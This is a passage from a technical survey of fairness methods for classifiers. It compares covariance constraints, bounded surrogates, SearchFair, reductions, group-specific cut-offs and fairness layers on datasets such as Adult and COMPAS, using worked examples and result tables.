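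### How a flexible model meets the constraint and keeps its gap

On Adult, the flexible model met the constraint almost perfectly on the test data, reducing the difference in average scores between men and women from 0.52 to 0.02, but the parity gap only fell from 21 points to 20. As explained earlier, a flexible model can equalize average scores by changing a few people's scores a lot, which leaves most decisions unchanged. Lohaus and colleagues trained with the hinge loss, the loss used in support vector machines, and an invented example shows how little such changes can increase it.

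The covariance can fall to zero without any decision changing. Suppose a model gives a score of +1 to 300 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women, and −1 to everyone else. The average scores are −0.4 for men and −0.8 for women, and the gap in acceptance rates is 20 percentage points. Lowering the scores of 20 refused men from −1 to −21 brings the men's average down to −0.8, so the covariance is zero, but the gap in acceptance rates is still 20 points. If those 20 men have low incomes in the records, the hinge loss does not change either, because it is already zero for a person with an unfavourable label and a score of −1, and it stays at zero as the score falls.

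Only regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps a model simple, makes a flexible model less likely to single out 20 people in this way. Lohaus and colleagues varied the strength of this penalty and the fairness threshold together, using 1,000 training and 1,000 test records from Adult. A stricter threshold reduced the parity gap under strong regularisation but had no effect under weak regularisation.

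The flexible model failed differently on COMPAS. Training required the difference in average scores to be zero, but on the test data it was still 0.24, compared with 0.39 without the constraint. Lohaus and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the model equalised the averages only for the people it was trained on. The constraint might have worked better with more data or a simpler model.

These results also depend on how Lohaus and colleagues tuned the models. In the main experiments, they chose the regularisation strength that gave the best accuracy, which favours settings where the constraint has little effect. In further experiments, they chose either the fairest setting with at least 90 per cent of the best accuracy or the most accurate setting with a gap below 5 points. With either procedure, the covariance constraint matched SearchFair on most datasets, including with the flexible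 model, but it still failed for linear rules on CelebA.

Lohaus and colleagues object that it is then unclear whether the constraint or the tuning made the rule fair. This may not matter much to a bank that only wants a fair rule, but it would matter if the bank relied on the constraint and tuned for accuracy alone, as people commonly do.

### Why the linear rules on Adult became nearly constant

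The linear rule on Adult had a gap of zero and an error rate of 24 per cent, the same error rate as a rule that predicts a low income for everyone. SearchFair and another method that targets decision rates gave the same result, so the covariance constraint was not the only cause.

The hinge loss and the small number of high earners probably both contributed. Among people with the same features, let a share $\eta$ have high incomes. If they all get a score $f$ between −1 and 1, their average hinge loss is

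$$\eta(1-f)+(1-\eta)(1+f)=1+(1-2\eta)f.$$

When $\eta$, the probability of a high income, is below one half, the expected loss is smallest at $f=-1$. A positive score can therefore give a lower loss only for people whose features make a high income more likely than not. In Adult, only about a quarter of people have a high income, so the rule has to combine several strong predictors to raise the probability above one half. Some of the strongest, such as being a husband, also reveal sex. If the constraint limits the use of these predictors and the other features never raise the probability above one half, giving everyone a score of $-1$ has the lowest loss.

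That rule satisfies demographic parity, but so would refusing every loan applicant. The zero in the table therefore doesn't show that the constraint succeeded, and it has to be read alongside the error rate. The flexible model kept its error rate of 18 per cent on Adult because it met the constraint without closing its gap.

### Do surrogates closer to the decision work better?

In 2023, Yao and colleagues compared the linear surrogate, which is the score itself, with several curved ones by adding each as a penalty to a linear classifier. They used the Adult, Bank Marketing and COMPAS datasets, with 70 per cent of the records for training, 5 per cent for tuning and 25 per cent for testing. The next table gives the parity gap in percentage points with its standard deviation, followed by the accuracy in per cent.

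| Surrogate | Adult | Bank Marketing | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 ± 1.8 / 83.8 | 19.2 ± 0.3 / 91.0 | 28.1 ± 3.5 / 66.6 |
| Linear | 6.0 ± 2.0 / 81.0 | 3.7 ± 4.1 / 89.2 | 3.9 ± 2.2 / 63.6 |
| Linear, recalibrated | 5.3 ± 1.0 / 81.5 | 3.2 ± 3.9 / 89.1 | 3.5 ± 1.3 / 62.6 |
| Hinge | 5.1 ± 2.5 / 80.8 | 3.5 ± 3.7 / 89.1 | 3.3 ± 2.1 / 62.5 |
| Log-sigmoid | 5.2 ± 2.5 / 80.8 | 4.3 ± 3.8 / 89.4 | 3.9 ± 2.1 / 62.9 |
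| Sigmoid | 3.3 ± 1.1 / 80.2 | 2.1 ± 4.4 / 88.9 | 3.4 ± 1.3 / 62.9 |
| Adjustable sigmoid | 2.9 ± 1.0 / 80.5 | 1.4 ± 3.1 / 88.9 | 3.0 ± 1.8 / 62.7 |

The linear surrogate removed 67 per cent of the gap on Adult, 81 per cent on Bank Marketing and 86 per cent on COMPAS. Replacing it with the sigmoid, whose steepness the user can adjust, narrowed the gap by another 3.1, 2.3 and 0.9 points respectively. Only the difference on Adult is large compared with the standard deviations.

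The comparison also favours the adjustable sigmoid in two ways. First, Yao and colleagues chose its steepness from five values, one of which gives the ordinary sigmoid, based on fairness on the tuning records, while the linear surrogate has no such setting. This choice can't have helped much on COMPAS, because the tuning records cover only about 264 people (5 per cent of the data), and a gap measured on so few has a standard error of about 6 points. Second, the linear surrogate had higher accuracy on all three datasets, so a heavier penalty might have given it a smaller gap at the sigmoid's accuracy. A fair comparison would hold either accuracy or the gap fixed.

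On Bank Marketing, the small gaps are less impressive because both constrained rules lost most of the unconstrained rule's advantage over answering "no" for everyone. Answering "no" for everyone would be right 88.7 per cent of the time, and the unconstrained rule beat that by 2.3 points. The linear surrogate reached 89.2 per cent and the adjustable sigmoid 88.9 per cent, which are leads of 0.5 and 0.2 points.

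Yao and colleagues' second method recalibrates the surrogate to match the measured gap. This slightly improved results with the linear surrogate on every dataset. On Adult, it made results worse with both sigmoids, raising the gap from 3.3 to 3.7 points with the ordinary one and from 2.9 to 3.7 with the adjustable one. They suggest that once the surrogate is close to the true gap, removing the remaining difference on the training records may not help on new people.

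They attribute the weakness of the linear surrogate to people whose scores are far from the boundary. They estimate the share of such people by counting the outliers in a box plot of the scores, which gives 7.61 per cent in Adult, 5.12 per cent in COMPAS and 0.82 per cent in Bank Marketing. The linear surrogate left its largest gap on Adult, which fits this explanation. But if far-away scores were the main problem, the sigmoid should have helped least on Bank Marketing, where they are rarest, and it helped more there than on COMPAS. The shares alone do not explain the differences between datasets, though with only three datasets and standard deviations this large, those differences may be noise.

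Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, proposed another bounded surrogate, which uses the hyperbolic tangent of positive scores and counts negative scores as zero. Over a grid of linear boundaries on artificial data with two features, their surrogate followed the true parity gap much more closely than the score did. However, the new surrogate, like the steep sigmoid, is not convex, so training may still fail to find a good rule.

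### One outlier or one rare feature can spoil a linear rule

*Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints* (Bendekgey and Sudderth, 2021) shows that a single outlier can greatly reduce the accuracy of a rule trained with the linear surrogate as a penalty. On an artificial dataset with two features, ordinary logistic regression had an accuracy of 89 per cent and a parity gap of 33 points. Adding the penalty reduced the gap to 3 points and the accuracy to 74 per cent. Bendekgey and Sudderth then added one person to the disadvantaged group, with a favourable label and feature values roughly a hundred times larger than everyone else's. The ordinary rule did not change, because it already classified this person correctly. The penalised rule again reached a gap of 3 points, but its accuracy fell to 53 per cent.

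The outlier's score is so high that it raises its group's average. Bendekgey and Sudderth's penalty uses the signed difference between the groups' averages, so training can keep lowering the penalty by raising this one score, largely regardless of how well the rule predicts.

They also worked out when this happens without any outlier. Take a yes-or-no feature that is more common in the favoured group, and suppose its weight is already very negative. Lowering the weight by one more unit adds about one unit of loss for each person who has the feature and a favourable label. For those with the feature and an unfavourable label, the loss is already close to zero. If $r$ is the share of all people who have both the feature and a favourable label, and $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the shares of each group with the feature, the average loss rises by $r$ and the penalty falls by $\lambda(q_1-q_0)$. The total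 therefore keeps falling without limit whenever

$$\lambda>\frac{r}{q_1-q_0}.$$

If 1 per cent of people have the feature and a favourable label, and the feature is 5 points more common in the favoured group, the critical value of $\lambda$ is 0.2. On Adult, Bendekgey and Sudderth found a critical value of about 0.066, which comes from the feature that marks people who work in protective services. Above that value, the weight on this feature goes to minus infinity. This clearly worsens the likelihood, which measures how well the predicted probabilities fit the labels, but has little visible effect on accuracy, because only 4 per cent of people in the data have such a job.

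The two-sided constraint of Zafar and colleagues avoids this runaway behaviour because it stops at a covariance of zero, and neither the loss nor the absolute covariance can fall below zero. But if zero covariance leaves a gap, as on CelebA, a user may want to push the covariance past zero to close it, and would face the same risk. An outlier also distorts the two-sided version, since it can make a disadvantaged group look favoured on average.

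The protective-services feature may also explain why linear rules can fail on data like CelebA. A large weight on a rare feature that is much more common in one group can shift that group's average a lot while changing few decisions. Lohaus and colleagues do not report which weights changed on CelebA, but this explanation would fit their result, in which the averages became almost equal while the gap and the error rate barely changed.

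Neural networks make the problem worse because they can learn such a feature. When Bendekgey and Sudderth trained a network on the CelebA images, the linear surrogate broke down almost immediately, with an average log-likelihood about 1,000 times worse than with other surrogates. The breakdown was less severe on two other tasks, where they started from networks already trained on other data. For logistic regression on Adult and COMPAS, their own surrogates performed about as well as earlier methods.

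### How much results change from one split to the next

A method that works on average can still fail on a bank's own dataset. *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) compared several fairness methods and found that their results were sensitive to how the data were split into training and test records. *FairPrep* (2019) could not reproduce these results directly, but found similar variability with default settings. It also noted that the earlier study had tuned the fairness methods but not the ordinary classifiers that some of them were applied to.

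*Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) found instead that the accuracy and fairness of each fair classifier it tested generally varied little across ten random splits of Adult, with two thirds of the records used for training. Low variability is expected on Adult because the test set has about 15,000 people, which keeps sampling error in the parity gap below 1 percentage point. But the paper reports similar results on its other datasets, so test set size cannot be the whole explanation.

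In Yao and colleagues' experiments on Bank Marketing, the gap under the covariance surrogate varied widely between splits, with an average of 3.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.1. A gap measured without its sign cannot be negative, so a few splits must have had gaps well above the average. The test sets contained about 495 people from the smaller age group. If a rule approves 10 per cent of them, sampling error accounts for a standard deviation of only about 1.3 points, so much of the variation probably came from training different rules on different records. The adjustable sigmoid had a standard deviation of 3.1 points on the same dataset, which is not much better.

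*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) trained many ordinary classifiers on different samples of the COMPAS records. Their overall error rates were similar, but the error rates for white and non-white defendants varied widely, and some models were unfair to white defendants. The average over all the models was close to fair. On German Credit, stable estimates required an enormous number of runs and showed no difference between the groups. On either dataset, a single constrained rule that looks fairer than a single unconstrained one is therefore weak evidence that the constraint makes decisions fairer, and even ten repetitions may not be enough on German Credit.

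### Different versions of the same data

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in set-up, and the Adult dataset is the best example. Yao and colleagues found a linear rule with a gap of 6 points and an accuracy of 81 per cent, while Lohaus and colleagues got a constant rule with an accuracy of 76 per cent. The latter had dropped four columns, including capital gains and capital losses, and trained on nine features. With fewer features, a rule has less information left once it can no longer use those tied to sex. Lohaus and colleagues also required a covariance of zero and used the hinge loss, whereas Yao and colleagues used a penalty of adjustable strength.

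The two studies also used different versions of COMPAS. Lohaus and colleagues compared white defendants with all others, and the unconstrained linear rule had a gap of 20 points. Yao and colleagues kept only white and Black defendants, and the gap was 28 points. The constrained rules had similar gaps of 3 and 4 points, but accuracy fell by 8 points in the first study and by 3 in the second.

*FFB* (2023), a benchmark of fairness methods that act during training, notes that small differences in how papers prepare and split the data have led them to report different accuracies on Adult and German Credit, apart from any differences between their methods.

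Studies also differ in what they measure. *Do we Reach Desired Disparate Impact with In-Processing Fairness Techniques?* (Radovanović, Delibašić and Suknović, 2022) compared the fairness value given by the linear surrogate with the true one. The two differed by up to about 21 per cent on COMPAS and 35 per cent on Adult, however strong the constraint was. This shows that the surrogate is a poor guide to the size of the gap, but not that the constrained rules were less fair than unconstrained ones, although others have cited it as evidence that constraints can produce unfair rules. On Adult, the unconstrained linear rule of Lohaus and colleagues had a difference of 0.86 in average scores and a parity gap of 0.25, so the two numbers can be far apart even without a constraint.

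The datasets have faults that better methods cannot repair. Adult comes from the 1994 census, and its label is whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars. Nobody decides to grant or refuse people a high income, so the "favourable decision" in these experiments is a prediction with no consequences. The threshold also affects the results. Few people earned more than 50,000 dollars, so a constant rule does well. With a threshold closer to the typical income, a constant rule would be wrong about half the time, and training would be much less likely to produce one.

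In COMPAS, the label records whether police arrested a defendant again, not whether the defendant committed another crime. If police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same behaviour, the labels exaggerate the difference in reoffending between groups. This does not affect the parity gap, which is computed without labels. Accuracy is measured against the labels, so part of the measured loss in accuracy may arise because the constrained classifier no longer reproduces a bias in the arrests.

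*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) observes that most studies have evaluated methods on one dataset at a time, usually COMPAS, Adult or German Credit, and that studies comparing several methods use the same datasets. The paper replaces Adult with Folktables, a newer collection of census data, and adds records on law students, school pupils and business loans. However, it tests a method that adjusts decisions after training, not the covariance constraint.

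## Which methods control decision rates directly, and what do they cost?

The covariance constraint can leave a large parity gap because training doesn't take the decisions themselves into account. Other methods measure the actual gap, during or after training, and adjust the rule until the gap is small. They usually require more computation, randomized decisions, or knowledge of each applicant's group.

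### SearchFair: a search for the right penalty

SearchFair, the method of Lohaus and colleagues, keeps each round of training convex and measures the gap between rounds. In each round it solves

$$\text{minimise over } w, b:\quad L(w,b)+\lambda\,R(w,b)+\beta\|w\|^2,$$

where $R$ is a convex stand-in for the parity gap and $\beta$ sets the strength of the regularisation. $R$ has a sign, so a large enough $\lambda$ pushes the rule past parity until it favours the other group. Suppose ordinary training favours group 1. The search then goes as follows:

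1. Train with $\lambda=0$ and measure the true gap, which is positive.
2. Train with $\lambda=1$ and check that the gap is now negative.
3. Train with $\lambda=0.5$. If the gap is still positive, continue between 0.5 and 1, and otherwise between 0 and 0.5.
4. Keep halving the interval. After ten halvings it is about 0.001 wide, and the method returns whichever end has the smaller gap.

If ordinary training favours group 0, the method uses a mirror-image penalty. If both starting values favour the same group, the user has to try other values or another $R$.

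Lohaus and colleagues used Wu, Zhang and Wu's hinge bounds, described earlier, for $R$. These bounds are too loose to guarantee a useful limit on the gap, but here they only need to shift the rule from favouring one group towards favouring the other.

The search relies on a theorem that the gap in the whole population changes continuously with $\lambda$. A continuous quantity that is positive at one value and negative at another must be zero somewhere in between, so some $\lambda$ gives exact parity. The theorem has six conditions:

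- The objective is strongly convex, which the squared penalty on the weights ensures.
- $R$ stays within fixed limits.
- There is a measure of distance between rules.
- A small change in the rule changes each person's score only slightly.
- In each group, the share of people who score exactly zero is negligible.
- The features have a probability density in each group.

Linear rules meet the second, third and fourth conditions if the features are bounded. They meet the fifth if training never returns the rule that scores everyone zero.

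The last condition fails when all features are yes-or-no answers, and the gap can then jump. In the earlier example, a covariance penalty moved the bank from approving all of group 1 and none of group 0 to approving 40 per cent of group 1 and all of group 0. With the logistic loss, the signed covariance as $R$ and no regularisation, the gap is 100 points for every $\lambda$ below 0.1 and −60 points just above it. At 0.1, the other 60 per cent of group 1 drops below the cut-off and all of group 0 rises above it. The search would converge on 0.1 and return a rule with a gap of −60 points. With many varied features such jumps are small, though in any finite sample the gap still moves in steps.

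Lohaus and colleagues point out that the theorem guarantees parity but not accuracy. On the Adult dataset, for example, the search found a rule that gives almost everyone the same decision. A second theorem gives conditions under which a fair and accurate rule exists, but it assumes a measure of similarity between people that is already predictive and nearly fair.

### Two-player methods

Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, treat training as a game. One player chooses the weights, and the other sets a penalty for breaking each limit. Choosing the weights requires a gradient, so the first player uses a differentiable surrogate for the gap in decision rates. Setting the penalties only requires checking whether the rule breaks each limit, so the second player can use the true gap.

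Suppose the limit is 5 points and the current rule has a gap of 12. The multiplier on the constraint rises, and the next training step puts more emphasis on lowering the surrogate. If the gap then falls to 3 points, the multiplier falls too. The surrogate is used only to set the direction in which the model's weights move, so its value can be far from the true gap without loosening the limit.

This game may never settle on a single rule, because the problem is not convex. The weights can keep switching between a rule whose gap is too large and one that overshoots. Cotter and colleagues therefore return a mixture of rules and draw one at random for each decision. They prove that a mixture of at most $m+1$ rules is enough for $m$ limits, so an upper and a lower limit on one gap need at most three rules. Their convergence proof for the basic version of the game assumes a routine that finds nearly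 the best weights in every round, but in practice they use ordinary gradient training. They also warn that a rule can satisfy a limit in the training data and break it later.

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar game but turns each round into an ordinary training problem with weighted records. Suppose a wrong decision adds 1 to the loss, and let $\lambda$ be the current penalty per unit of gap in favour of group 1. Approving someone in group 1 then adds a further $\lambda/p$ to the loss, and approving someone in group 0 subtracts $\lambda/(1-p)$, where $p$ is group 1's share of the records. With equally large groups and $\lambda=0.1$, both amounts are 0.2.

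| Past borrower | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, repaid | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Group 1, defaulted | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Group 0, repaid | −0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Group 0, defaulted | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Each record's weight is the difference between its two costs. Any classifier that accepts weighted records can use these weights, and the finished rule does not need the sensitive attribute. The algorithm repeatedly trains a classifier, measures its true gap and updates the penalty. The result is a random mixture of the classifiers from all rounds.

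Agarwal and colleagues prove that this mixture has nearly the lowest training error of any mixture that meets the limits, and give finite-sample guarantees. For both results, they assume that each round minimises the weighted number of mistakes. This is hard to do exactly for linear rules, so users normally train on a surrogate such as the logistic loss.

This method limits the difference between each group's decision rate and the overall rate. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of fact sheets on fairness tools, the difference between two groups can therefore be up to twice the bound the user enters. With only two groups, a bound of $\varepsilon$ limits the gap between their rates to $\varepsilon/\max(p,1-p)$, where $p$ is one group's share of the records. This limit is $2\varepsilon$ for equally large groups and about $1.1\varepsilon$ when one group makes up 10 per cent of the records.

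Recent papers extend the approach to decisions with more than two outcomes. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) also handles several fairness definitions at once, and *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) uses a training loss designed for this setting.

### What random decisions mean for applicants

Suppose rule A's approval rate is 20 points higher for men than for women, and rule B's is 10 points higher for women. A bank that uses A for a random third of applicants and B for the rest has an expected gap of zero. Randomising doesn't change the decision for applicants on whom the rules agree. Someone whom only A approves has a one-in-three chance of a loan, and could be refused one day and approved the next with the same application. The bank has to choose a rule at random separately for each applicant, because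 using one randomly chosen rule for everybody would leave a gap of either 20 points in favour of men or 10 in favour of women.

Xian and Zhao (2024), in *Optimal Group Fair Classifiers from Linear Post-Processing*, note that random decisions may be impossible to justify in fields such as criminal justice, and that people may see them as inherently unfair. One remedy they mention is to replace the random number with one computed from the applicant's own data by a fixed formula. The same application then always gets the same decision, though the decision is just as arbitrary.

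Mixtures are also awkward to run. *FIFA* (2022), which combines the reductions approach with a loss for imbalanced data, points out that the bank has to store every classifier in the mixture. Storing them all is easy for linear rules but a serious burden for large neural networks. A grid-search version of the reductions approach avoids the problem by trying a range of penalty weights on the fairness constraints and keeping one classifier.

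### Adjusting decisions after training

The simplest way to control decision rates is to train an ordinary rule and then give each group its own cut-off. In the earlier table, the four men scored 4, 6, 7 and 8 and the four women 1, 2, 3 and 5. With cut-offs of 6.5 for men and 2.5 for women, the bank approves the top half of each group, a rule it can explain in one sentence. But the bank then refuses a man who scored 6 and approves a woman who scored 3, and it has to know every applicant's sex.

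Xian and Zhao also give a version that does not see the sensitive attribute at decision time. It uses two predictors, one for the probability $\eta$ that an applicant repays and one for the probability $q$ that the applicant belongs to group 1. For demographic parity between two groups, their result reduces to approving an applicant if

$$\eta-\kappa\,(q-p)>\tfrac12,$$

with a single number $\kappa$ that a linear program chooses so that the gap stays within the limit. Take $\kappa=0.1$ and equally large groups. An applicant with $\eta=0.53$ and $q=0.9$ gets 0.49 and is refused, while one with $\eta=0.47$ and $q=0.1$ gets 0.51 and is approved. If the bank knows each applicant's group, $q$ is 1 or 0, and the formula becomes a cut-off of 0.55 for group 1 and 0.45 for group 0.

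The covariance penalty gave the same formula earlier for unrestricted scores, with the penalty weight in place of $\kappa$. Xian and Zhao choose $\kappa$ based on the decision rates, whereas under a covariance constraint the average scores determine the weight.

The version without the attribute depends on how well it predicts group membership. Xian and Zhao prove that errors in $q$ can add to the gap, but not if the predictor is calibrated, meaning that among people with the same predictions, the stated probability of belonging to group 1 equals the true share. In their experiments on four datasets, calibrated predictors brought the gap closer to the chosen limit and allowed smaller gaps. Calibration uses up records, though, which reduces accuracy somewhat. They also found that very strict limits can lower accuracy sharply without improving fairness on new people, and advise choosing the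 limit on validation data.

As with the covariance constraint, changing the overall cut-off breaks parity, so the bank has to redo the adjustment if its lending budget changes.

### A test of seven years of methods

Researchers have proposed many methods to improve on group-specific cut-offs. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested whether these methods succeed. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with between 49,000 and 2.3 million records each. The 20 methods tested were four ordinary learning algorithms and their combinations with five fairness methods, including the reductions approach.

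Earlier comparisons had two faults. They often tested a method that allowed some disparity against cut-offs that allowed none, and the methods started from models of different quality. Cruz and Hardt corrected the first fault by computing the best cut-offs for every level of disparity. To correct the second, they used "unprocessing", which takes a fairness-constrained model and chooses group-specific cut-offs for accuracy alone. This shows how accurate the model's scores would be without any fairness requirement.

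On each dataset, they picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and adjusted its cut-offs. At every level of disparity, this model's accuracy matched or beat that of all the others, within 95 per cent confidence intervals. The reductions approach was among the best of the other methods, but it took about ten times as long to fit as the gradient-boosted trees it started from.

This is strong evidence for cut-offs, but Cruz and Hardt equalised error rates rather than decision rates, and they did not test the covariance constraint. Group-specific cut-offs also use race in every decision, which the reductions approach need not do. The result also depends on having accurate scores to adjust. Their best models all used gradient-boosted trees, and no method based on logistic regression came close to the best combinations of accuracy and fairness. If a bank insists on a linear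 rule, its scores may be too inaccurate for cut-offs to be the best correction.

### The best possible rule at partial fairness

*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) explains why cut-offs do so well. Of all possible decision rules, including those that use the sensitive attribute, the ones that best trade off the decision maker's goals against full or partial demographic parity approve everyone in a group whose probability of repaying is above that group's cut-off. If a bank approves a man with a probability of 0.5 and refuses another with 0.7, swapping the two decisions keeps the men's decision rate the same and reduces the expected number of defaults.

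Earlier proofs covered only complete parity. The new theorem covers any level of fairness and many other measures, some of which can favour people with lower probabilities of success. It assumes that the true probabilities are known and that there is only one measure of fairness.

A rule can behave as if it had group-specific cut-offs even when group membership is not an input. Wilms and Heitz ran an existing algorithm on the Adult dataset that trains a logistic regression for accuracy while controlling an approximation of the parity gap, without sex as a feature. When they set the target gap to 5 points, the rule in effect lowered the cut-off for one sex and raised it for the other, though less sharply than the optimal rule. A later section discusses whether the law should treat such a rule differently from explicit cut-offs.

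### Fairness layers

A fairness layer is a final step in a neural network that changes a batch of scores as little as possible to meet a fairness condition. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* shows how to train a network through such a layer, so that the rest of the network adapts to the correction. The layer enforces the condition on every large batch, including batches of new people.

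For classification, that paper's condition is equal average scores, because a limit on decision rates would not be convex. The layer therefore guarantees the same thing as the covariance constraint. In the example with four men and four women, the average score is 6.25 for men and 2.75 for women. Subtracting 1.75 from every man's score and adding 1.75 to every woman's gives the nearest scores with equal averages. The bank then approves two men and two women at a cut-off of 4.5, three men and two women at 4, and three men and all four women at 2.5.

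The layer needs to know each person's group, and a person's score depends on who else is in the batch. An exact condition would be too restrictive for small batches, so the paper lets individual small batches exceed the limit and guarantees only that the average violation meets it as the number of batches grows.

Training through the layer improved accuracy. On CelebA, with one of five network designs, accuracy was 91.8 per cent, against 88.8 per cent when the correction was applied only after training. Networks trained with a heavy penalty on the difference in average scores were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

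### How the methods compare

| Method | Guarantee on the training sample | Guarantee on new people | Group needed for each decision | Computing | Explaining the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance constraint | Similar average scores | The same, up to sampling error | No | One convex problem per threshold | One set of weights |
| SearchFair | Gap near zero, if the search does not hit a jump | The same, up to sampling error | No | About 12 convex problems | One set of weights |
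| Cotter and colleagues | Gap within the limit, on average over the draws | None | No | One longer, non-convex run | Up to three rules, drawn at random |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Gap within the limit, on average over the draws | Up to sampling error | No | Often 20 to 50 rounds of training | Many rules, drawn at random |
| Group-specific cut-offs | Gap within the limit | Up to sampling error | Yes | Almost none after training | The top share of each group |
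| Xian and Zhao, without the attribute | Gap within the limit, if the group predictor is calibrated | Up to sampling error | No | Two predictors and a linear program | Two models combined |
| Fairness layer | Similar average scores in each large batch | The same | Yes | A small optimisation for every batch | Depends on the rest of the batch |

SearchFair is the closest replacement for the covariance constraint if a bank wants one linear rule and cannot use the sensitive attribute to make decisions. Its twelve rounds of training take little computation for a linear rule. Computation matters more for the reductions approach on large datasets. Xian and Zhao found that this approach did well on Adult, but that with 20 rounds it fell behind on a census dataset of 1.66 million people.

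### Checking a rule trained with the covariance constraint

A bank may still use the covariance constraint, for instance because its software supports no other method. The bank can then check the result in five steps.

1. **Split the records.** Set aside one part for training, one for choosing the threshold and one for the final test, with enough people from the smallest group in each.
2. **Standardise the features.** Subtract each feature's training average and divide by its standard deviation. This does not change what the constraint permits, since the weights adjust, but it makes any penalty on the weights treat all features alike. It also exposes extreme values, which can distort the covariance.
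3. **Try a range of thresholds.** Train without the constraint, measure the covariance, and set $c$ to fractions of it from 1 down to 0. For each rule, measure the true gap and the accuracy on the second part of the records, with the cut-off the bank will really use. Keep the most accurate rule whose gap is within the target, and compare it with a rule that gives everyone the same answer. If no threshold works, the bank needs another method.
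4. **Test once.** Measure each group's decision rate on the third part of the records and report it with a confidence interval, along with the gap and the ratio.
5. **Repeat the whole procedure** with other random splits, to see how much the result depends on which people were in the training data, and measure the gap again whenever the cut-off changes.

The fourth step often gives a less reassuring result than the gap alone. Suppose the test set contains 3,000 people from one group and 200 from the other.

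| | Approved | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 900 of 3,000 | 30% | 28% to 32% |
| Smaller group | 50 of 200 | 25% | 19% to 31% |
| Parity gap | | 5 points | −1 to 11 points |
| Ratio of the rates | | 83% | 65% to 107% |

The rule seems to pass the four-fifths rule, but the true ratio could easily be below 80 per cent.

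## Can the constraint handle error rates, several attributes or continuous ones?

The covariance constraint extends to error rates, several attributes and continuous attributes. It stays convex for any number of groups as long as it compares average scores. Limits on errors, on the share of variance an attribute explains, or on every kind of dependence are closer to what users want, but they make the training problem non-convex.

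### Error rates

A bank that trusts its labels may care more about making mistakes equally often in each group than about equal decision rates. In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) call a difference in misclassification rates between groups "disparate mistreatment". The false positive rate is the share of people with label −1 whom the rule scores above zero, and the false negative rate is the share of people with label +1 whom it scores below zero.

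Both rates are step functions, so Zafar and colleagues again use a covariance. They replace the score with

$$g(y,x)=\min(0,\;y f(x)).$$

The value of $g$ is zero for everyone the rule classifies correctly. A borrower who repaid but scored −0.4 has a $g$ of −0.4, and a defaulter who scored 3 has a $g$ of −3. Setting $g$ to zero for everyone with label +1 limits the constraint to false positives, and setting it to zero for everyone with label −1 limits it to false negatives.

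A rule that makes no mistakes always satisfies this constraint, though it can easily violate a limit on the score covariance. But the constraint measures how wrong the scores are, not how many errors the rule makes. Suppose each group has 100 defaulters, and the bank wrongly approves ten in one group with scores of 0.1 and one in the other with a score of 1. The averages of $g$ are equal, but the false positive rates are 10 and 1 per cent.

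### Solving the convex-concave problem

Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average sizes of the errors in the two groups, that is, the averages of $-g=\max(0,-yf)$. The covariance limits then become

$$m_1-m_0\le d,\qquad m_0-m_1\le d,\qquad d=\frac{c}{p(1-p)}.$$

Each average is a convex function of the weights, so each limit contains one convex function minus another. Zafar and colleagues describe $g$ as convex, but it is concave. This error is harmless because the difference has the same form either way.

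They solve the problem with a heuristic for convex-concave programs. Like Olfat and Aswani's algorithm, it starts from an initial rule, replaces the subtracted function with its tangent, solves the resulting convex problem and repeats. In the first limit, each member of group 0 whom the current rule misclassifies contributes $-yf$ to the tangent of $m_0$, and everyone else contributes zero. The second limit treats $m_1$ the same way. If no weights satisfy the approximate limits, the heuristic allows violations but penalizes them, and it increases the penalty in later rounds.

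Suppose two defaulters in group 0 score 0.4 and −0.2. The tangent includes the first person's score and leaves out the second person's. If the next rule gives them −0.1 and 0.3, their errors add up to 0.3, but the tangent gives −0.1, so the approximate limit is stricter than the true one.

The procedure can stop at a local optimum that depends on the starting point, so the bank cannot be sure it has the best permitted rule. Zafar and colleagues reported in 2019 that standard convex-concave solvers do not support the reversed program, which minimises unfairness under a limit on the loss. They also found no convex-concave form for error rates among the people a rule approves or refuses, such as the share of approved borrowers who default.

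### Results on COMPAS

Zafar and colleagues tested the method on data about roughly 5,280 Black and white defendants in the COMPAS dataset. A positive prediction is that the defendant will be arrested again, so a false positive harms the defendant. The unconstrained logistic regression had a false positive rate of 35 per cent for Black defendants and 17 per cent for white defendants. Its false negative rates were 31 and 61 per cent, respectively.

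The table gives accuracy in per cent, then the gaps in false positive and false negative rates in percentage points. A positive gap means a higher rate for Black defendants.

| Limit on | 2016 version | 2019 version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.8 / 18 / −30 | 66.4 / 18 / −29 |
| False positives | 66.0 / 6 / −14 | 65.3 / 3 / −10 |
| False negatives | 66.2 / 3 / −10 | 65.6 / −5 / −1 |
| Both | 66.1 / 3 / −11 | 65.4 / −2 / −3 |

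In the 2019 version, limiting both kinds of error removed most of both gaps and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Always predicting no new arrest would be right for 53 per cent of these defendants, so the constrained rule kept most of the unconstrained rule's advantage over that baseline. With about 1,590 people in the test set, a gap in false positive rates measured on a single split has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the remaining gaps could be due to chance.

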